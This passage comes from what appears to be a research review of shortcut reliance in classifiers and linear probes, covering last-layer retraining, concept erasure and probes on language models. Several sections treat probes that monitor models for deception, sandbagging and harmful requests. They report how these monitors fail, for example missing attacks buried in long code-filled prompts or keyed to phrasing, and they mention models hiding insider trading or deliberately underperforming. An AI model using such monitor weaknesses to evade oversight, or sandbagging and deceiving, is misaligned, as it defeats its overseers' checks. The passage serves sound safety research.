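Other methods keep the representation fixed and increase the influence of conflict samples without needing labels that identify them. The simplest uses only class labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on held-out data, drawing equally often from each class. On CelebA, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7%. Blond people are rare in CelebA, so balancing the classes raises the share of blond men in the data from 0.9% to about 3%, even though men are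 only about 6% of blond people. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, class balancing had no effect.

Even a few conflict samples help a lot. LaBonte and colleagues started with a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group's samples with samples from the same class but a different group. Averaged over four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group samples gave 67% of the improvement that the fully balanced set gave over ordinary training.

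LaBonte and colleagues also tried training the network on 95% of the training data and retraining the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes at both stages. On three of the four datasets, this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over training on all the data at once. They could not explain the gain, because both parts had the same group imbalance. Hill and colleagues later found a clear benefit from retraining only when the new layer's data were better balanced, so the gain may not be general.

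Automatic feature reweighting goes further by using the network's own mistakes. In Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, the network trains on 80% of the training data, and the last layer is then refitted on the other 20%. Each sample's weight in this second fit is proportional to

β·e^(−γp̂),

where p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β is one divided by the size of the sample's class, and γ sets how strongly the method emphasises mistakes. At γ = 4.4, a sample with p̂ = 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of one with p̂ = 0.95 in the same class. A second term in the loss keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

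On Waterbirds, this value of γ gave the four groups close to equal shares of the total weight (23%, 15%, 31% and 31%). On CelebA, no value of γ came close to equal shares, because the network makes many mistakes on blond women as well as on blond men, and the women, who are far more numerous, receive most of the added weight. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the best possible weighting from the original predictions and the class labels, but this weighting didn't balance the groups either. With group labels, the same last-layer fit reached about 86% on CelebA, instead of 82.0%. A network's errors therefore identify conflict samples well only when errors have few other causes.

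LaBonte and colleagues selected samples by disagreement instead of error. They adjusted the last layer on the held-out samples where the trained network differed most from a copy of itself earlier in training. This needs class labels only for the selected samples, sometimes as few as 20. It came close to balanced retraining, but on some datasets so did a random selection of the same kind. On CelebA, disagreement reached 83.9% and random selection 80.2%, a difference smaller than the variation in the random results.

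The table compares these methods with NeuronTune, which removes activations and is described below.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer, ordinary sampling | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | None |
| New last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | None |
| Disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | Choosing settings |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | Choosing settings |
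| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | None |
| New last layer, balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | Fitting and choosing settings |

The numbers are worst-group accuracies from separate papers, so small differences mean little. The Waterbirds column is the least informative because every method except automatic feature reweighting used the standard validation set, where half of each class is on the "wrong" background. Even an ordinary refit on that set reached 88.0%.

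Methods that use group labels only to choose settings can need very few of them. On Waterbirds, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues got nearly the full improvement with five validation images that had group labels. But someone still has to know the spurious feature to label those images.

### Switching off activations

NeuronTune removes activations that seem to cause errors. For each class and each activation, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, compute

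median size on misclassified samples − median size on correctly classified samples.

If an activation is stronger on misclassified examples of any class than on correctly classified ones, the method sets it to zero and then retrains the last layer. An activation that is strong when the network gets waterbirds wrong and weak when it gets them right probably responds to something like the land behind them. The method isn't meant to separate core activations from spurious ones, because an activation can carry both features.

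Removing activations, rather than just retraining, accounts for much of the effect on CelebA and MultiNLI. When Zheng and colleagues retrained on class-balanced training data without removing activations, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% on CelebA and 63.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 83.1% and 72.1% with removal. Choosing the activations using the training set instead of held-out data gave only 58.5% and 42.0%, presumably because a network makes few informative mistakes on samples it has already fitted. The method therefore needs held-out samples on which the shortcut fails, though it needs no group labels.

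In another test on CelebA, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the selected activations by a constant instead of setting them to zero. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3% with a factor of 0 (using validation images for the retraining as well), 71.5% with 0.2 and 73.0% with 1. A factor of 0.2 reduces an activation's variance by 96% but didn't make the classifier more robust, apparently because the retrained layer compensated with a weight five times as large. In this case, at least, the size of individual activations doesn't explain the reliance on gender.

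That seems at odds with the gain from whitening on CelebA. However, whitening changes the variances of whole directions, including those in which many activations move together, and it may affect activations that NeuronTune doesn't select. The two studies also trained the last layer differently, and how strongly training favors large activations depends on the penalty and the length of training.

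Holstege and colleagues combined whitening with three of these last-layer methods. On Waterbirds, whitening improved balanced retraining and automatic feature reweighting. For NeuronTune, it was better than standardization but not significantly better than no preprocessing. Most other differences were not significant, and on MultiNLI whitening made NeuronTune 0.8 points worse. They attribute the lack of further improvement to the other methods having already made the classifier rely less on high-variance directions in most cases. If so, methods that never measure variance still reduce this reliance.

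### Erasing the easy feature

If the easy feature is known and labelled, one could remove it from the representation before fitting the probe. Linear concept erasure tries to do this. The older method, iterative null-space projection, trains a probe to predict the unwanted feature, and then removes from every representation its component along the probe's weights w:

x′ = x − (w·x)w/‖w‖².

It then trains another probe on what is left, and repeats these steps until no linear probe can find the feature.

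Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, point out that this procedure relies on a probe with the same weakness the procedure is meant to fix. A probe trained to detect the easy feature may also use the hard one if the two are correlated in the training data. They prove that this can happen even when each feature has its own activations and the easy feature separates its classes perfectly. It is enough for the hard feature to also separate the samples closest to the boundary, because the max-margin probe can then use it to widen the margin. This extends the geometric argument of Nagarajan and colleagues.

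For example, if each representation has the form (unwanted feature, task feature) and the probe for the unwanted feature has weights (0.5, 0.5), projecting out the probe's direction turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). The unwanted feature is still present, and the task feature has changed sign. Further projections can't undo this mixing, and enough of them remove both features entirely.

To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues started from classifiers that didn't use the unwanted feature, so a good removal method should not have changed their accuracy. In one artificial task, the label was whether a sentence contained a number word, and the unwanted feature was the sentence's length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster the more strongly length and label were correlated. On MultiNLI, removing the negation feature reduced accuracy to chance at every level of correlation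 except zero. On two sets of tweets, removing the author's gender or race left accuracy below 60% when that feature was correlated with the label.

Stopping sooner can also make the classifier rely on a feature it did not use before. In the artificial task with 80% agreement, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several projections. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length. Training a network against an opposing probe, the other removal method tested, also failed to remove the unwanted features completely.

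Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these main experiments, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect weights that no longer suited the changed representation. Their theory assumes a frozen representation, which fits how probes are used. They conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways, but they tested only two such methods.

A later method, *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), doesn't train a probe. The paper proves that no linear predictor of the unwanted feature can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of that feature. LEACE whitens the representation, removes the direction that covaries with the feature, and reverses the whitening. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, it changes the representation least. For a yes-or-no feature it removes at most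 one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so repeating it can't destroy the whole representation.

Erasing the easy feature can still damage a correlated hard feature. If e and h agree on 95% of samples in the earlier example with activations (3e, h), their correlation is 0.9. Erasing e then leaves the single value h − 0.9e, which is ±0.1 on agreeing samples and ±1.9 on conflict samples. Its sign still gives h, but by a small margin on most samples. If the second activation also contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its sign would match h on 98% of samples before the erasure, but the sign of the remaining value would match h on only 58% of agreeing samples. If e and h always agreed, erasing e would erase h as well. Fitting the eraser on decorrelated samples would leave h intact, but that requires the balanced data that the remedy was meant to do without.

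The same example shows how limited the guarantee is. The sign of h − 0.9e matches e on 95% of samples, even though the average of h − 0.9e is the same for both values of e. The few samples where h and e disagree lie so far from zero that a convex loss disfavors using this sign to predict e. Among samples with h = +1, the value is 0.1 when e = +1 and 1.9 when e = −1, so it determines e exactly within that class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing a feature overall from erasing it within each class of the task.

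More recent erasers are designed to preserve task information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which removes the representation's covariance with the unwanted feature, as LEACE does, but also preserves its covariance with the task label. In the two-activation example, this second constraint only scales up h − 0.9e. The larger scale helps a penalised probe, but an unpenalised probe can get the same result with larger weights. SPLINCE also requires labels for both features, and neither constraint determines which part of a shared signal belongs to which feature.

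## Studies of probes on large language models

Erasing a feature or balancing the groups requires someone to know the unwanted feature and label it. This is rarely possible for probes on large language models. People train these probes to detect properties such as truth, deception or harmful intent, and many unknown features may correlate with those properties in the training data. The probes often do badly on new datasets, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the new data may differ in ways unrelated to an easier feature.

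Many of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, chance is 0.5, and an exactly reversed ranking has an AUROC of 0.

### True statements and matching words

The clearest case of two competing features comes from probes for truth. A language model reads a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the probe receives the model's activations at the final full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They approximated the activations for a statement as

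x = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones.

The product τp is +1 if the city and the country match and −1 if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Truth is the XOR of two simpler features, the match and the negation, like the parity in the bit strings. Truth and matching always agree in affirmative statements and always disagree in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fit the labels equally well with either.

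For a probe that uses the difference between the two class averages, it's easy to work out what happens. Trained on affirmative statements, its weights are proportional to t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is then proportional to

‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The probe classifies negated statements correctly if the network represents truth more strongly than matching, and gets them backwards if the network represents matching more strongly.

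Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found both outcomes in different layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They trained logistic regressions on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, these probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, where the direction learned from affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated ones, as the formula predicts. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, t_G explained more than t_P, and the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements.

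This comes close to comparing a simpler feature with one that explains more variance, a comparison that could have been made with the image networks of Lampinen and colleagues. Truth is harder to compute than matching and appears in later layers. But probes relied on truth in the middle layers, where it explained more variance, even though their training data contained no negated statements. The comparison isn't controlled, because much else changes between layers, but it favours variance over simplicity as the explanation for which feature a probe relies on.

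It is less clear that the early probes neglected an available truth feature. According to Poulis and colleagues, the model had not yet computed truth in those layers. Training a probe at layer 7 on affirmative and negated statements together would test this. High accuracy on negated statements alone would not settle it, since a probe could get them right by reversing the matching feature.

At layer 12, Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data gave a direction that worked on both affirmative and negated statements. It also separated true from false statements joined by "and" or "or" better than before. Even with this feature balanced, logistic regression was right only 79% of the time on 104 replies from role-play scenarios, some of them lies, compared with 94.5% on new topics. A method that used the estimated t_G and a direction for negation was right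 95% of the time on the role-play replies and 93.9% on new topics.

The second method also corrected for statement length, so its advantage on lies may not come entirely from avoiding misleading features. But logistic regression did have other features to use. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities.

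### Equally accurate probes with different reliance

Negation completely reverses the relation between matching and truth. Other correlated features change a probe's score more gradually, and AUROC can miss this. Suppose a probe for good service in restaurant reviews adds 1 to the score for good service and 0.5 for good food. Every review with good service still scores higher than every review without it, so the AUROC is 1 even though food quality affects the score.

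Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested for shortcut reliance in probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts in which a second feature agreed with the label 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, then edited test texts to change only the second feature. For example, to change the gender in a biography, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Klein measured reliance as the average change in the probe's score after an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two classes. This measure is 0 if the edits cause no net change and 1 if they move the score as far as a change of class would.

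The table gives the range of this measure among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, with 90% agreement in training.

| Label | Second feature | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative or positive review | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
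| Negative or positive review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

All of these probes had an AUROC above 0.95. The rank correlation between AUROC and reliance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings, so choosing the most accurate probe would not have avoided the problem.

Comparing the two features of product reviews helps show whether the probes' reliance comes from their own training data or from what the language model learned earlier. In ordinary reviews, negation words occur in 64% of negative and 30% of positive texts, while first-person words are about equally common in both. If the reliance came from a link that the model had learned from natural text, it should have been greater for negation. Instead, raising agreement in the probes' training data from 50% to 90% increased typical reliance by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. At 50%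 agreement, the net effect of the edits mostly disappeared, except in the restaurant reviews.

In those reviews, the direction for good service and the direction for good food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. Because the two directions overlap, a probe that uses the difference between class averages will respond to the food even if its training data are balanced. This differs from preferring an easier feature. Klein did not measure whether any of the second features was easier than the label, and food is not obviously easier to judge than service. The study is strong evidence that language-model probes rely on correlated features, but not that they favour easy ones. The edits are also imperfect. Klein kept only those that two language-model judges accepted, which was 41% for restaurant reviews, and the judges' agreement was only poor to moderate.

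Labels for the second feature were enough to choose better probes, even without edited texts. When Klein selected the layer and other probe settings by performance on conflict samples, reliance fell by 0.02 to 0.15 in the three cases where it had been substantial, while AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. Erasing the second feature before training the probe helped more. The erasure used the difference between the feature's two values within each class of the label, which kept the label from contaminating the estimate, as it can when the eraser ignores the classes. For surgeons and nurses, erasure reduced reliance from 0.22 to 0.07 in a logistic regression trained on Qwen's activations, with no loss of AUROC.

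### Requests that sound harmful

Probes for harmful requests could plausibly use the way people phrase such requests as a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines to distinguish malicious from ordinary requests, using the last layer of several language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets, but the classifiers recognised at most 43% of malicious requests from two other datasets, and in one case none. Classifiers trained on larger models didn't reliably do better.

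By itself, this result shows only that the classifiers failed to transfer. In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to replace the harmful part of each malicious request and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When the researchers had these requests paraphrased, the figure rose to between 83% and 100% for the two datasets they tested. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the difference.

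That covers three of the four combinations in a full test, leaving out harmful requests in ordinary phrasing. The malicious requests from other datasets come close, since they are harmful and presumably phrased differently from the training data, and the classifiers mostly missed them. Vocabulary also seems to matter, since the classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

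Some evidence also suggests that these cues are easy. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on held-out requests from the training datasets. A shortcut was therefore available, but the probes may not have used the same one. The experiments don't show how clearly the last layer represents harmfulness itself. Training a classifier on malicious requests together with their harmless copies would help measure that.

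### Deception probes and the choice of components

In most other studies, nobody has identified the competing feature. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find out which parts of a representation transfer, without first knowing what those parts contain. They averaged the layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B over each of the model's replies. The training data were honest and deceptive replies in role-play scenarios. In two of the three test datasets, Insider Trading Report and Insider Trading Confirm, a model acts as a stock trader and may hide its use of an insider tip. In the third, Sandbagging, a model may deliberately do badly on a test.

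A logistic regression trained on the role-play data had an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. To test whether the representation lacked the necessary information, Yoo and Skapars computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations and trained new probes on the target data within these components. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on Sandbagging. The components therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but training on the role-play data produced weights that used it poorly.

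Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better subset of the 100 components. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on part of the target data, until no addition improved it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, and the target labels influenced only the choice of components. They made the final measurement on target samples not used in the search. The selected subsets averaged 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

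The table compares the results on the two datasets where the original probe did worst. A language model made the selection in the last row.

| Input to the probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components from the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Simpler ways of choosing the components did not match the search. Choosing the same number of components by highest variance worked as well only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe was already good. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all the activations.

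Yoo and Skapars also ranked the components by their weight in a probe trained on the target data, then refitted the weights on the role-play data. This did well on Insider Trading Report, but on Sandbagging the AUROC was below 0.5. The components were useful for detecting sandbagging, but with the role-play weights the probe must have ranked the replies backwards overall. A component therefore has to distinguish honest from deceptive replies in the same direction in both datasets, and in about the right proportion to the other components. This would explain why neither ranking works, since each is based on only one dataset.

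Selecting components from descriptions needed no target data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should generalise. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. These 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. They also did better than the other 81 components combined and the 19 components with the highest variance. The descriptions suggest that the components that transfer encode the contrast more abstractly, while those the original probe relied on reflect details of the role-play scenarios. But Yoo and Skapars did not alter any component inside the model to check what it encodes, and they never isolated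 a competing feature.

These results partly count against a simple account in which high-variance directions are shortcuts and low-variance ones carry the feature of interest. Yoo and Skapars conclude that a component's variance does not predict its usefulness. Their comparison with the highest-variance components shows that high variance isn't enough for good transfer, but the simple account would predict that too. The stronger evidence against the account is that every component the search chose was among the 100 with the highest variance, in a representation with 4,096 activations, so the components that transferred also had high variance relative to the whole representation.

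*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes subspaces for deception and sycophancy built from a model's activations while it plays different personas. Probes trained on the leading components of these subspaces generalised better across datasets than probes trained on the raw activations. The variance in these subspaces comes from differences between personas, and the first component separates harmful personas from harmless ones.

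The theory of weight penalties and margins implies only that probes favour high-variance directions, whether or not these are shortcuts. In the role-play data, scenario details may account for much of the variance. In the data on true and false statements, however, truth explained more variance in the middle layers than the simpler competing feature did. Rescaling the 100 components to equal variance before fitting, as in whitening, would test more directly whether variance caused the deception probe's poor weights.

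### Failures to transfer that have other explanations

Combining several datasets can also create an association between a feature and the label. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict language learners' proficiency from 6,049 texts in nine corpora covering seven languages. They measured agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The average kappa was 0.587 when training and test texts came from the same corpora, and 0.379 when the test corpus was absent from training.

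The corpus a text comes from is a likely shortcut. Only two of the 806 texts in the Italian corpus are above the lower intermediate level (B1), and one of the English corpora has only one text below it. A probe that detects Italian can therefore rule out the upper intermediate and advanced levels almost without error. Topic and exam question also differ between corpora.

However, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did not vary any of these features separately, and raters may also have applied the levels differently. A baseline that used only text length and average sentence and word length also declined, from 0.446 to 0.336. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences that would affect any method. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of their advantage from the language models' activations did not carry over to a new corpus. Nonlinear probes also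 failed, so the linear form of the probe wasn't the main problem.

Probes can also fail on harder versions of the task they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC on similar statements about five cities was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can evaluate a two-city statement without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France. The probe may have learned to detect the result of that check, but the longer statements also differ in other ways, including their length.

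On Google's Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores over the prompt. The probe missed 13.7% of short requests for help with cyberattacks but 99.1% of long ones, in which computer code surrounded the request. The cause is clearer here, and it is the averaging rather than a correlated feature. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 1,000 tokens supplies only about 0.1% of the scores averaged.

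Averaging seems to be the main problem. Another probe had weights trained in the same way, but it scored each new prompt by the highest value of a moving average instead of the overall average. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the information was still available to a linear probe. But it also raised false alarms on 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

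An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on shorter prompts. Training on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. So a probe can fail badly on a new kind of data for reasons unrelated to simplicity bias, and adding that data to the training set can fix it. If broader training data fixes a probe, that isn't evidence that the original probe used a shortcut.

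### What the training data must contain

Negated statements and long prompts both helped because each was a kind of example that had been missing. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how far one kind of example can replace another. The probes, mostly on Gemma-3-27B, predicted whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could lead to physical harm, or whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the test data included four kinds of conversation for stakes, four for harm, and six for instructions.

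With all kinds of conversation mixed together, the median probe needed 22 samples to make half of its eventual improvement for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions. When a probe trained only on the kind of conversation used in the test, it needed about 7 samples for the first two targets and 11 for instructions, so instructions were not much harder to learn within one kind of conversation.

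Probes differed much more in how well they transferred from one kind of example to the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. On real conversations, these numbers fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing for no good reason, contradicting a source it was supposed to use, or adding embellishments. A probe trained only on refusals could separate the classes by detecting refusal, which wouldn't help it detect embellishments. This shortcut is plausible, but Checkervarty did not test for it. Another possible explanation is that the model does not represent failing to follow an instruction as a single property.

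More samples of the same kind would not fix either problem. Adding affirmative statements never supplies a conflict sample, in the earlier theory's terms, where truth and matching disagree. Checkervarty cites Kirch and colleagues (2026) for a similar conclusion, that closing a gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

In three of the four test sets for harmful replies, every prompt occurs once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that uses only the topic scores at chance. Building the training data from such pairs would block this shortcut in advance, because topic would not predict the label there either.

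Harmful behaviour is often rare, which makes varied positive examples hard to collect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether many negative examples could compensate in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails with 1 to 10 positive examples. Using 1,750 negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes. In a test for dishonest answers, using 340 negative examples raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the advantage almost vanished.

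The extra negative examples made little difference when the email probes were tested on spam text messages, which they weren't trained on. AUROC rose by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positive examples and fell by 0.011 with 50 to 150. This is what one would expect if the extra negatives didn't break the correlations among the positives. From a thousand ordinary emails, a probe can learn that some feature of the spam, such as an exclamation mark, is also common in harmless messages, but not which of the remaining features shared by the few spam emails makes them spam.

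Synthetic positive examples can introduce a new correlation with the label. Doubling the positive examples with text from a language model raised AUROC by about 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. But multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style. This is plausible because only the positive class contained generated text, so its style predicted the label. They also found that some generated emails were nearly identical, which might explain the decline on its own. Generating negative examples with the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

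### Decodable features in random networks

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that researchers too readily take a successful probe on a language model as evidence that the model represents a concept as a direction. Their reason is that many features can also be decoded linearly from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. The real networks they studied were image models, but the argument applies to any representation.

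Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation with two hidden numbers, each between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned these numbers into the input of a small network. In some runs the network kept its random weights, and in others it was trained to output the two numbers. The researchers then fitted linear regressions in both directions. The forward regression predicts the hidden numbers from the network's activations, as a probe does. The reverse regression predicts the activations from the hidden numbers, and its R² is the share of the activations' variance that the two numbers explain together.

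| Network with 1,024 activations | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained without a weight penalty | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with a weight penalty | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Random networks reached a forward R² of about 1 with around 100 activations, so a probe can't distinguish the three cases, but the reverse regression can. In the network trained with a penalty, the top two principal components explained 99.6% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network.

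The penalty discourages the network from reading from low-variance directions, as it does for a probe, so it pushes the network to represent the two numbers more strongly. Training a language model similarly pushes it to represent whatever helps it predict text, but may push it much less to represent a property that somebody later decides to probe for.

However, probes cannot decode every property from an untrained network. The simulation was an easy case, with only two hidden numbers and a probe that had to recover smooth functions of the input. Hermann and Lampinen could not decode a parity from their untrained networks, and an untrained language model contains no information about which country Paris is in. Decoding a complex property successfully is therefore still informative about training, particularly if the same probe fails on a network with random weights.

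Reverse predictivity also needs a suitable comparison, because a single property of a sentence will explain little of a language model's total variance when thousands of other properties vary too. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that the reverse R² for r independent factors can't exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components, and suggest dividing by this maximum. Comparing two features directly, as Poulis and colleagues did for truth and matching, may be more useful for predicting which of them a probe will rely on. This requires data in which the features sometimes differ. If the data contain only affirmative statements, truth and matching have the same value in every sentence, so their reverse R² is identical however the network represents them.
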